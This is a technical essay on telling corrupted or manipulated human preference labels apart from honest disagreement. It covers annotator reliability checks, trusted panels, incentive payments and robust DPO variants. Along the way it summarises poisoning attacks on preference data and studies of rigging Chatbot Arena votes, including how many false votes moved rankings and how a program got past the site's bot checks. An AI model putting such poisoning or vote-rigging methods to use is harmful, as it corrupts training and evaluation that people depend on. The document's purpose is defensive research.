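In tests with 400 simulated users who each gave 50 labels, keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points across four settings. However, the simulated users' preferences were all based on the same reward model. A real user who values brevity might often choose the weaker model because its answers are shorter, and would lose influence as a result.

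The attentiveness scale stops at zero, so it cannot represent someone who systematically prefers the weaker model. An investigator should look for such people separately. A user who clicks at random has about a two-in-a-billion chance of choosing the stronger model five or fewer times in 50 comparisons. Such a record would therefore rule out carelessness, but not an unusual preference.

### Votes on public leaderboards

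Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS leaderboard whose votes Makur and Singh tested, has many of the same problems as a preference dataset. Visitors vote without knowing which models wrote the answers, and the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used records of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate attacks. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 false votes, or about 0.2% of that total, and moving a lower-ranked model up four places took 381.

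The site's operators told the researchers that they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the rankings. An anonymous Reddit user has claimed to have manipulated them to win bets on prediction markets, so some attempts may have gone unnoticed. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes an October 2024 test of the live site, in which a program sent 100 queries and submitted a vote despite the site's bot checks. In the paper's simulations, adversaries who supplied 10% of the votes could change the rankings substantially.

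Chatbot Arena uses commercial services to block bots, limits how much each visitor can do, and compares the votes from each internet address with past voting patterns. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a formal version of that comparison. It calculates how probable a user's votes would be if that user voted like everyone else, then flags anyone whose votes are less probable than those of 99% of simulated ordinary users. This threshold also flags 1% of honest users. The test caught crude simulated attackers but missed those that otherwise resembled ordinary users. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), filtering suspicious votes reduced the effect of manipulation, but the most effective strategies still raised a model by more than six places.

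A surprising change in the rankings is weak evidence of fraud, because a few careless votes could have the same effect as dishonest ones. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

None of these studies documents a paid annotator who falsified preference labels for an outside party. Wu and colleagues say it could happen if an adversary took annotation work through a crowdsourcing site or paid existing annotators. Liu and colleagues think fatigue, lack of expertise and the temptation to save effort are common causes of bad labels. An investigator should therefore consider cheating to save time separately from sabotage.

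### Three kinds of bloc

The main objection to using annotators' records is that people can agree with one another for many reasons. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators consistently prefer answers that the other 80 reject. They may be an honest minority, such as people who want short answers, they may share a language or culture in which a certain tone seems rude, or someone may have told them what to choose. In all three cases, they would have low reliabilities under the Bradley-Terry version of Dawid and Skene's model. If the 20 are honest, reversing their distrusted labels is worse than ignoring them, because reversed labels count as votes for the answers these annotators dislike.

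A single reliability score per annotator can also hide a group that disagrees about only one subject. Suppose an annotator labels 500 pairs with a reward gap of 1 and has reversed preferences on the 50 that concern politics. The annotator chooses the usual favourite 68% of the time overall, compared with 73% for everyone else. Among 100 ordinary annotators, chance alone would produce about one record this low. But on the political pairs, the annotator chooses the usual favourite about 13 times, compared with about 37 for an ordinary annotator. Breaking the records down by subject makes the disagreement obvious, but it doesn't show that the labels were deliberately corrupted, because people also hold sincere, unusual views on politics.

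The strength of the agreement within a bloc is more informative. Honest people who share the same values still make random errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with their own earlier choices only 68% of the time. If several annotators agree with one another on 95% of similarly difficult pairs, this suggests that they copied answers, used the same software or followed a common rule. The rule may be innocent. For example, a supervisor may have told one team to choose the shorter answer whenever they were in doubt, so the investigator should compare the instructions that each team received.

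### Timing, account links and payments

Records of how the annotators worked can help explain why a bloc agrees. Reading two 300-word answers at 250 words a minute takes more than two minutes, so an account that labels such a pair every ten seconds is almost certainly not reading them in full. Skipping the reading explains random answers well, but not why 20 fast annotators would all favour the same product. If the 20 accounts also started work within minutes of each other and stopped together, coordination becomes more likely, unless the developer had released a batch of work at that time or the annotators were on the same shift.

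Links between accounts can show that 20 apparent annotators are one person. A shared internet address is weak evidence because colleagues or members of a household may use the same one. A shared device or payout account is stronger evidence, but the person may have opened the extra accounts to earn more money, with no interest in the outcome. The developer can still conclude that the 20 accounts don't represent 20 independent opinions.

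Payment records are the most direct evidence of motive. Secret payments from a company to annotators who favour its product suggest deliberate corruption, because a minority who honestly preferred the product would favour it without being paid. Ordinary pay can also affect labels, because annotators who earn a fixed amount per label have a reason to rush, and those who earn bonuses for agreeing with the majority have a reason to hide their real preferences.

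Suppose the investigator starts with a 1 in 20 chance that a bloc is coordinated, and the labels are equally likely whether or not it is. The investigator then finds that the bloc's members share a payout account. If 30% of coordinated blocs share an account but only 1% of honest ones do, the chance of coordination rises to 61%. The investigator has to estimate those percentages from experience with similar platforms. A shared account would be much less suspicious if an outsourcing company collected pay for its staff.

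If someone altered the stored file, the annotators' working records may all look normal, because the false labels would be spread across many annotators who did nothing wrong. The investigator should compare the file with the original records on the labelling platform, if these survive. Written explanations can also expose altered labels. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference gave a short reason for each choice, so if an adversary reversed only the label, the reason would still support the original choice.

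## Collecting new answers that separate the explanations

If the original records are gone, an investigator can still question the annotators again. The simplest test is to show the same people the same pair on the same screen. In the misfitting dataset, A beats C 62% of the time, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 88% from the other two pairs. If the annotators gave those labels, for whatever reason, they should choose A about 62% of the time again. They should choose A about 88% of the time if that was their original rate and someone altered the stored file. With 50 new answers, the two rates are nearly four standard errors apart.

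This check can't catch annotators who falsified their own labels, because they can do the same again.

### Seven questions and their predictions

Other questions change one thing about the original comparison. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive and shows what each explanation predicts about a surprising result. The last row uses a trusted panel, a small group of annotators whose identity and honesty someone has checked without relying on their labels.

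| New question | Random error | Cyclic preference | Context effect | Differences between people | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator, same screen | Answers often change, in no consistent direction | The same cycle returns | The result returns | Each person mostly repeats their answer | Dishonest annotators repeat theirs; an altered file doesn't match the new answers |
| Outputs in the opposite order | No consistent shift | No consistent shift | A shift, if position was the cause | No consistent shift | No shift, unless the adversary favoured a position |
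| Question reworded | No consistent shift | Little shift | A shift, if wording was the cause | Less disagreement, if people had understood the task differently | Little shift |
| "No preference" allowed | People use it mostly on close pairs | People rarely use it | People often use it, if forced choice was the cause | People rarely use it | Dishonest annotators rarely use it on their targets |
| Different annotator | Two people disagree as often as one person does with themselves | Others may not share the cycle | The result returns | Two people disagree more often than one person does with themselves | Honest newcomers don't reproduce the result |
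| Third option added | The odds between the first two stay the same | The odds may change, because people must break the cycle | The odds change in the direction the effect predicts | The odds may change, but neither original option gains share | Dishonest annotators still choose their target |
| Trusted panel | A chance result disappears | The cycle returns at a similar rate | The result returns on the original screens | The result returns, if the panel has the same mix of people | The result disappears |

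When honest people relabel a suspicious pair, an anomaly caused by chance disappears just as one caused by corruption does. In a large file, the most suspicious pairs will include many that have only a few labels, which happened to be unusual. The investigator can guard against this by using half of the original labels to choose the suspicious pairs and the other half to measure how far those pairs deviate from the expected answers.

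People also change their answers when the question hasn't changed, as they did 32% of the time in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The investigator should therefore repeat some questions unchanged, change only one thing in each of the other repeats, and look for a shift in a consistent direction. In the earlier example of a bias towards the first output, the difference between the two orders would reach two standard errors with about 40 labels in each order.

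The order in which two responses are shown may not affect which one annotators prefer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of responses and found no bias towards the first or the second. It also found that annotators who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses, which may be a sign of indecision.

Adding a third option is worthwhile only if annotators originally saw more than two outputs at once. To test for a cyclic preference, the investigator has to ask the same person about every pair in the cycle more than once, so that the true-and-error model can distinguish real cycles from mistakes.

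### Disagreement within and between annotators

Repeated questions also show how much of the disagreement is persistent. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, for any pair,

chance that two annotators disagree − chance that one annotator gives two different answers = tau / 2

where tau is the persistent disagreement. To see why, consider someone who chooses A with probability p. This person gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). If everyone has the same p, two people disagree exactly as often as one person does with themselves. If p varies from person to person, two people disagree more often, by twice the variance of p. Tau is four times that variance.

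The table applies this to four populations that would all choose A over C 62% of the time:

| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives two different answers | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 62% of the time | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| 62% always choose A, 38% always choose C | 47% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 24% always choose A, 76% have no preference and pick at random | 47% | 38% | 0.18 |
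| 71% choose A 88% of the time, 29% always choose C | 47% | 15% | 0.64 |

If annotators contradicted themselves 15% of the time, tau would be 2 × (0.47 − 0.15) = 0.64. Most of the disagreement would then come from consistent differences between people, which averaging more labels would not remove.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know what kind of annotator they are. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes the estimate of tau too high. Leaving several days between the two questions and mixing them with unrelated pairs reduces this problem.

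Having few labels per pair causes the opposite error. The simplest estimate of tau uses the square of the observed average preference. This makes tau too low by (1 − mu²)/n on average, where mu is the average preference and n is the number of ordinary labels. With three labels on the A–C pair, the estimate would be 0.31 too low. Counting how often different annotators disagree avoids this bias.

### What a "no preference" button adds

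In the third population above, 76% of people have no preference, but we can't tell this from repeats alone. The results would be the same if those people had opinions but were so unsure that they chose each answer half the time. If the interface offers "no preference" as an answer, the share who choose it is alpha (the share of responses without a preference), and the share who choose A minus the share who choose C is mu.

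The button can't replace repeats, because nobody in the first two populations would press it. Both would still give 62% for A and 38% for C, even though people in one population waver and those in the other split into two groups with firm preferences. Repeats and the button together determine mu, tau and alpha.

Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, explain more generally why an extra answer helps. They suppose an analyst knows which answers each type of person might give, but not what share of people belongs to each type. One question can reveal these shares, except in rare coincidences, only if the analyst can match every type with a different answer that it might give. Two answers are too few for three types (always A, always C and no preference), but adding a "no preference" button gives each type its own answer.

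The "no preference" button is even more useful if people without a preference don't choose at random. Suppose 42% of annotators prefer B, and the other 58% have no preference but pick A because it is longer. A wins 58% of the forced choices even though everyone with a preference prefers B. With the button, 42% choose B and 58% choose "no preference".

Two buttons, such as "equally good" and "too different to compare", are even better than one because, as Saravanan and colleagues note, a single button combines both reasons for not choosing. If the A–C misfit arose because A and C are hard to compare, many honest annotators should press "too different to compare" on that pair. The investigator should also check how quickly people press these buttons, since annotators can easily use them to avoid reading.

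### How many answers to collect

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many answers are enough to choose the right response to disagreement on every comparison in a set. Their rule asks for more information if alpha is above one threshold, personalises if tau is above another, and otherwise averages the labels. For Q comparisons, a margin g (the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold) and a total error probability d, it is enough to collect the following for each comparison:

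- 32/g² × ln(6Q/d) repeat pairs;
- 128/g² × ln(6Q/d) ordinary labels;
- 2/g² × ln(6Q/d) answers with the "no preference" option.

For 100 comparisons, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, ln(6Q/d) is ln(12,000), or 9.39. Each comparison therefore needs about 30,000 repeat pairs, 120,000 ordinary labels and 1,900 answers with the button. All 100 comparisons together would need about 3 million repeat pairs.

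Their simulations had 360 comparisons, a margin of 0.13 and 512 ordinary labels per comparison. For a 5% chance of error, the formula would require about 20,000 repeat pairs per comparison, but they tried only 2 to 64, along with the same number of answers with the button. They report that the two kinds of data together reliably identified the right response.

The bounds are conservative partly because they allow for the most variable answers possible. For instance, if only 2% of people have no preference, the variance of a single answer is less than a tenth of the worst case. The bounds also add up the chances of error across all comparisons and guarantee that every comparison is right. The simulations measured the share of comparisons that were right, which is an easier standard.

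Ordinary standard errors are a better guide for planning. For one comparison, 400 repeat pairs keep the standard error from the repeats at or below 0.05, and 100 answers with the button keep alpha's standard error within the same limit. With only 64 repeat pairs, the estimate for a comparison whose true tau is 0.02 would still exceed a threshold of 0.15 about 15% of the time. An investigator who can't collect 400 repeat pairs for each comparison can spread 400 over 100 similar comparisons. This gives a good estimate of their average tau but doesn't show which comparisons are unusual.

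Repeats can also help assess an individual annotator. In a model by Liu and colleagues, someone who reads carefully on a share c of questions gives the same answer twice with probability

1/2 + c × (1 − w)/2

where w measures how much careful annotators waver. If w is 0.1, a fully careful annotator agrees with themselves 95% of the time, and one who clicks at random on a fifth of the questions does so 86% of the time. About 60 repeated questions would bring this difference to two standard errors. By comparison, Liu and colleagues estimate that checks by an expert would take 100 to 500 questions per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined.

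But careful people may waver much more than that. If the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from fully careful annotators, w would be 0.64. The careless annotator would then agree with themselves 64% of the time, and the investigator would need about 700 repeats. Unreliability also has no natural cut-off, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied smoothly between annotators.

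### An adversary who never wavers

In the fourth population above, 29% of annotators always choose C. They may sincerely prefer it, or someone may be paying them to choose it. Either way, tau is 0.64, the order of the outputs makes no difference, and nobody in the group presses "no preference". Adversaries who answer consistently therefore pass the repeat test and look like a sincere minority.

Asking the same question again doesn't help separate sincere annotators from paid ones. Both groups can only answer C, so no matching can give each group a different answer, as the matching condition of Kops and colleagues requires. If the investigator asks twice, both groups answer C twice. Repeated observation makes types easier to identify only if the types behave differently on some of those occasions.

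The investigator therefore needs a question that honest annotators and corrupted ones would answer differently. Suppose the annotators who choose C say that A is too long. The investigator can shorten A without changing its content and ask again. People who honestly objected to its length should choose A more often, while people told to choose C have no reason to switch. The test is weaker if the adversary has anticipated it, or if the annotators had another honest reason they didn't mention.

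### Asking a trusted panel

An honest quirk should appear again when other honest people from the same population answer, but the effect of corruption should not. If the A–C result is an honest quirk, a trusted panel should choose A about 62% of the time. If the original labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and someone corrupted their labels, the panel should choose A about 88% of the time. With one answer each from 27 people, the investigator can tell these rates apart with about a 5% chance of error, whichever explanation is true.

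Suppose 17 of 20 panel members choose A. This result is about 11.5 times as likely under corruption as under an honest quirk. An investigator who had put the chance of corruption at 1 in 20 would now put it at 38%. If only 13 of the 20 chose A, the result would favour the honest quirk by 35 to 1.

A panel can also expose attacks that leave no misfit. In the earlier attack that promoted a product, about 45 panel answers spread over the 16 altered pairs would show that honest people don't favour it. In the well-fitting dataset, where the adversary made B look worse, about 250 answers on the A–B pair would be enough. If an adversary instead flipped a random 10% of labels, lowering a rate from 73% to 68%, the investigator would need about 1,000 answers on that pair.

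The number of people matters as well as the number of answers. If 62% of people always choose A and the rest always choose C, asking five people ten times each still gives only five independent answers, so the estimated share choosing A has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that the panel may differ from the original annotators. If the original annotators disliked long answers and the panelists are specialists who value detail, the panel might choose A 88% of the time even if no one corrupted the original labels.

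To check whether the panel has different tastes from the original labelers, the investigator can also give it pairs that nobody suspects but that involve the same subject and the same kind of difference, such as a long answer against a short one. If the panel disagrees with the original labels on those pairs too, different tastes probably explain the disagreement. If it disagrees only on the suspicious pairs, corruption becomes more likely. The panel should see the original screens and instructions, and its members shouldn't know which pairs are under suspicion.

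Honest panel members can also be unreliable. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one person's labels for visibility in camera frames served as the reference for everyone else's. When this person relabelled 232 frames three months later, 54% of the labels changed, mostly to a neighbouring category. The investigator should therefore repeat some questions within the panel and not treat any one member's answer as the truth.

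An adversary who reached the annotators may also reach the panel. If 3 of 30 members always choose C and the rest choose A 88% of the time, the panel's rate for A falls to 79%. With 9 such members it falls to 62%, and corruption looks like an honest quirk in how people choose. Recruiting and paying the panel separately from the annotators makes this harder, especially if few people know that the panel exists.

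A reliable panel can also help repair the data. If its members choose the better output on easy pairs 95% of the time and the labels in the file favor it 86% of the time, random flips on 10% of the labels would explain the difference. A developer could use this as the flip rate that rDPO requires. The estimate is valid only if the flips were random and the panel was no more attentive than the annotators, since less attentive annotators would produce the same gap.

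### Paying for honest answers

Economists have designed payments that reward honesty even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024), an annotator's pay for comparing A with B depends on the answers of two other people, one comparing C with B and the other comparing C with A. An annotator who chooses A earns the most if the others prefer C to B and A to C. Someone who honestly prefers A has reason to expect those answers, because that preference suggests that A is good and B is bad.

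The scheme was tested on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 75% of these people would have received positive payments for their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. The test used people of similar age and background to avoid large violations of transitivity.

As Chen and colleagues point out, the payment works as a test of transitivity. It would therefore discourage honest intransitive answers, one of the patterns the investigator is trying to detect. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An annotator who honestly chooses A over B receives the lowest payment, −2, because the others say that B beats C and C beats A. Lying would earn the annotator the highest payment, +2.

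A newer scheme pays annotators for agreeing with a randomly chosen peer on each pair of answers. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that, under their assumptions, honesty gives annotators the best chance of reaching any level of payment, so even those who dislike risk do best by being honest. To stop annotators from agreeing on a rule such as "always choose the first answer", they suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each person. Rephrasing can change preferences, though, so an investigator should avoid it when testing for context effects.

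The guarantee also requires that a peer be more likely to agree than disagree with an honest answer. In the population where 38% always choose C, members of that minority agree with a random peer 38% of the time if they are honest and 62% if they lie. Paying for agreement could therefore encourage them to lie, which would hide the persistent disagreement that the repeat test measures.

In both schemes, annotators would earn the same if they all reversed every answer as if they all told the truth. Both schemes also assume that annotators care only about these payments. The 2024 paper explicitly excludes people who want to distort the ranking, and someone whom an outsider pays more could ignore the bonus.

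Liu and colleagues base bonuses on monitoring instead, for example on how often annotators agree with their own earlier answers. This puts no pressure on minorities to conform. In their model, a bonus that rises steadily with measured agreement works better than a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. Going from 100 to 400 monitored answers cuts the developer's loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter with the rising bonus, but only to a little under half with the fixed bonus. But both a consistent saboteur and someone who always picks the longer answer would earn the full bonus.

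For diagnostic questions, a flat fee with enough time to read is probably safer than any of these bonuses, because it gives honest people no reason to hide an unusual answer.

### A procedure, including when to stop

1. Keep an untouched copy of the file. Choose the suspicious pairs with half of the labels and check them with the other half. If the misfit is no larger than chance would produce, stop looking for its cause.
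2. Before collecting anything, write down what each remaining explanation predicts, how many answers to collect, and which results would count for or against it.
3. Give the suspicious pairs back to the original annotators on the original screens, after several days and mixed with ordinary pairs. If the new answers fit the model and the recorded ones don't, investigate who had access to the file.
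4. Compare disagreement within and between annotators. If tau is close to zero, look for a cause that affects everyone, such as position or wording. If tau is large, find out which annotators disagree with the others and on what subjects.
5. Change the order, the wording and the available answers, one at a time, on randomly chosen questions. If the surprising result appears only under some of these conditions, treat it as a context effect.
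6. If some annotators keep giving the surprising answer, ask for their reasons and edit the outputs to test them.
7. Give the suspicious pairs and comparable ordinary ones to a trusted panel large enough to distinguish the predicted rates.
8. Combine the results with the records of timing, account links and payments. Conclude that someone corrupted the labels only if the result fails to recur among comparable honest people and other evidence shows how someone could have produced it.
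9. Stop without a verdict if the remaining explanations predict the same answers to every question the investigator can afford, if no comparable panel is available, or if the planned number of answers still fits more than one explanation. Record which explanations remain and the range of honest choice rates that each allows. Don't keep collecting answers until one explanation wins, because testing after each of ten equal batches raises a 5% false-alarm rate to about 19%.

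## What each mistake costs and how to act under doubt

A developer who stops without a verdict still has to decide what to do with the disputed labels. In the misfitting dataset, annotators chose A over B and B over C 73% of the time, but A over C only 62% of the time. The developer could fit the Bradley-Terry model to every label, delete the A–C labels and fit the rest, or use a richer choice model that reproduces all three rates. The table gives each method's predictions and its average error over the three pairs:

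| Method | Predictions (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Error if someone flipped A–C labels | Error if all labels are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on every label | 62%, 62%, 73% | 12 points | 11 points |
| Bradley-Terry without the A–C labels | 73%, 73%, 88% | 0 | 9 points |
| Richer model on every label | 73%, 73%, 62% | 9 points | 0 |

As in the Hodge decomposition, fitting every label gives reward gaps of 0.5 between A and B and between B and C. If someone flipped A–C labels, the true gaps are 1, so the fit has halved them. Deleting the A–C labels raises both gaps to 1, but then the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If people honestly chose A 62% of the time, that prediction is 26 percentage points too high.

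The usual method, fitting Bradley-Terry to every label, has the largest average error under both explanations. If the labels are honest, its one advantage over deletion is that it spreads its error evenly and is never 26 points off on a single pair.

All three methods rank A highest, so a developer who only wants to pick the best answer can use any of them. The choice of method matters when a system trains on the rewards. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give A, B or C, and the drift penalty has a strength of 1. The model gives C 9% of the time after training on rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but 19% of the time after training on rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. If C is an unsafe answer, keeping the flipped labels roughly doubles how often users see it.

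### Treating honest choices as corruption

This mistake is most likely to harm people who disagree with the majority. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) reports that developers commonly take a majority vote on each pair, which already discards these people's labels.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study preference data that is missing something that affects the labels, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or passing mood. They call this hidden context, and they prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by Borda count whatever the hidden context is.

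Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and each gains 20 points from the information, while everyone else loses 1 point by reading it. Including it gives users an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

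Treating the minority's labels as errors makes this worse. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels are random flips would correct the 80% majority to 100%, and the reward model would learn that nobody wants the information.

Borda count misses the benefit because it records only how many alternatives an output beats for each person, not by how much. This can be useful, since it keeps a few people with extreme preferences from dominating. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output. In general, though, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

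They also measured the effect of mixing two goals in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, where annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both parts gave the harmful answer a higher reward than the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for the one trained only on helpfulness. A developer who mistook the harmlessness labels for sabotage and deleted them would end up with the model trained only on helpfulness.

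Some methods make this mistake by design. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, train image generators on people's choices between pictures. They count both careless errors and sincere but unusual tastes as "minority" labels, and give them less weight. In one of their examples, the dataset records the right-hand picture as the winner, but 18 of the 25 people they asked preferred the left-hand one. The other seven agreed with the label, so it was probably someone's real preference.

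Zhang and colleagues' method gives a label less weight if the model keeps disagreeing with it and the model's predictions for that pair vary during training. To show that such labels do harm, they flipped 20% of the labels at random, which wiped out about half the improvement that ordinary training had produced on one measure of image quality. They acknowledge that random flips differ from real minority labels, so the experiment shows that errors are harmful but not that sincere minority preferences are.

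Removing inconsistent annotators carries a similar risk, as in PluriHarms, where it changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### Treating patterned errors as random flips

A developer may be right that some labels are wrong but misjudge how they went wrong. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared ordinary DPO with Dr.DPO, a version designed to withstand noisy labels by giving less weight to pairs that the model fits badly. They trained a small language model on the Helpful and Harmless dataset after flipping some labels, either at random or according to the answers' lengths, so that shorter answers seemed better. The table shows how often the trained model favoured the better answer in test pairs:

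| Labels flipped | Random flips: DPO | Random flips: Dr.DPO | Flips by length: DPO | Flips by length: Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

Dr.DPO did better than ordinary DPO at every rate of random flips. When labels were flipped by length, it was far ahead at 10% but fell behind at 20% and stayed behind at higher rates. This is probably because the honest labels become the surprising ones and lose weight, which is also why R3M strengthened the product-promoting attack.

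Chance can apparently move these scores by a few points, since ordinary DPO scored lower with 10% of labels flipped by length than with 20%. But Dr.DPO trailed by 5 to 7 points at all three higher rates, so the reversal is probably real.

Cho and colleagues' own method, GAPO, was best or tied for best in every row. It briefly nudges the model in the direction that most weakens its preferences across a batch of pairs, then gives less weight to the pairs whose preferences weaken most. A developer can't tell from these weights which labels are false. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random, 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth. Deleting the lowest-weighted fifth would therefore discard more than two honest labels for every false one.

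### Treating corruption as real choice

Switching to a richer choice model without removing any labels leaves the false ones in the training data. No published experiment seems to have trained a Bradley-Terry model and a more flexible preference model on the same poisoned labels and compared the damage. The closest evidence concerns random labeling errors.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares two ways of estimating preferences among K answers when people's true choices follow a single reward per answer. An unrestricted model estimates each pair from that pair's labels alone, while a reward model pools all the comparisons that involve each answer. The guaranteed limit on the largest error is roughly √K times as large for the unrestricted model.

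With 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, their formulas give these limits:

| Number of answers | Unrestricted model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 25 points | 4 points |

These are upper limits, so typical errors may differ less. They also assume that a single reward per answer is correct, which favours the reward model.

Pooling evidence across pairs makes any one pair harder to corrupt, but it spreads the error to other pairs. In the earlier example of ten answers with one pair off by 1.5, an unrestricted model would learn the whole shift. A Bradley-Terry fit, which pools the pairs, would move that pair's reward gap by only 0.3, but it would also shift the gaps of 16 other pairs by 0.15 each. Neither model protects against a patterned attack, such as the one that promoted a product.

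How a system uses the preferences can add to the damage. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, warn of "fragile consensus" in methods that look for an answer no rival can beat. If the best answer wins by a slim margin, a small change in the choice rates can reverse the result. This happened to A in the earlier example where an adversary switched 15% of the A–C labels.

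Strategic annotators can also do damage because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, Borda count rewards tactical voting. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so A comes first. If the two who prefer B falsely choose C over A, A's win rate drops to 60% and B comes first. The false labels help B even though they are all on comparisons between A and C.

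### How much a wrong choice model matters

A developer could ignore small departures from the choice model if they caused only small errors in the learned rewards. Most research on whether they do concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their actions.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset, human behaviour can be as close as you like to the assumed model in every situation and still make the inferred reward badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible between any two rewards.

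The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. A very narrow spike in probability at one recorded steering angle barely alters the person's overall behaviour but greatly alters how likely that action was. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice because someone has to construct them for the particular dataset.

The encouraging result limits the average squared error in the reward to

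(2 / c) × average divergence between the true behaviour and the model

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The constant c describes how sharply the data can distinguish between rewards. Under these conditions, halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so a better choice model guarantees a tighter limit.

For a single pair in the Bradley-Terry model, c depends on the slope of the logistic curve, which is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so 2/c rises from 8 to 44. The guarantee is much weaker if the data include easy pairs, where the curve is nearly flat and a small change in the choice rate implies a large change in the gap.

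Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of human choice led to small errors in the inferred reward. They tested this in simple navigation tasks and in a game where players land a spacecraft, using both simulated biases and real players. But the theorem applies only when c is above zero for both the true behaviour and the model, and they give a simple navigation example where this condition fails.

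Skalse and Abate object to these assumptions in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They argue that more than one reward usually fits the data best, and that squared distance measures the difference between two rewards poorly. For example, rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are very close to −0.02, −0.01 and 0 by that measure, but they rank the options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all possible behaviors in the same order.

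*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) worked out which departures from the assumed model of human choice still leave the inferred reward equivalent to the true one. The later paper allows the inferred reward to differ from the true one by up to a chosen distance. For standard models such as Boltzmann rationality, it proves that the inferred reward stays within that distance exactly when the person's behaviour is what the model would predict for some reward within that distance of the true one. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

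Under this condition, the theorem can show that a departure is harmless only if a fit test cannot detect it. The misfitting dataset doesn't match the Bradley-Terry predictions for any rewards, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The well-fitting dataset matches the predictions for rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0, so the theorem applies if those count as close enough to 2, 1 and 0.

### Overestimating beta

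A wrong rationality parameter (beta) does no harm by Skalse and Abate's measure, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged. But their analysis assumes the learner sees all of the person's behaviour. When the learner has only a few answers, beta also determines how much weight it gives each one.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, find that overestimating beta is much worse than underestimating it. For instance, suppose the true reward gap is 1 and the annotator's beta is 0.5, so the annotator picks the worse output 38% of the time. At least three of five labels will then favour the worse output 28% of the time. If exactly three do, a learner deciding which output is better by a gap of 1 will favour the wrong output, with odds of 1.6 to 1 if it uses the correct beta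 and 148 to 1 if it uses a beta of 5.

Underestimating beta does less damage because an error-free annotator's choices still favor the right reward at any positive beta, though the learner is less confident in it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low.

They also suggest estimating beta by telling people which reward to pursue and counting their mistakes. In their experiments, four such rewards with five answers each were enough to improve the results, even when the simulated people had systematic biases. This wouldn't expose an adversary, who could answer the calibration questions honestly.

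### Why an adversary changes the picture

Random errors are less harmful than these results suggest. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that DPO and similar methods can keep their error near zero despite randomly flipped labels if the preferred and rejected answers are easy to tell apart. The share of flipped labels they can tolerate approaches 50% as the number of labels grows.

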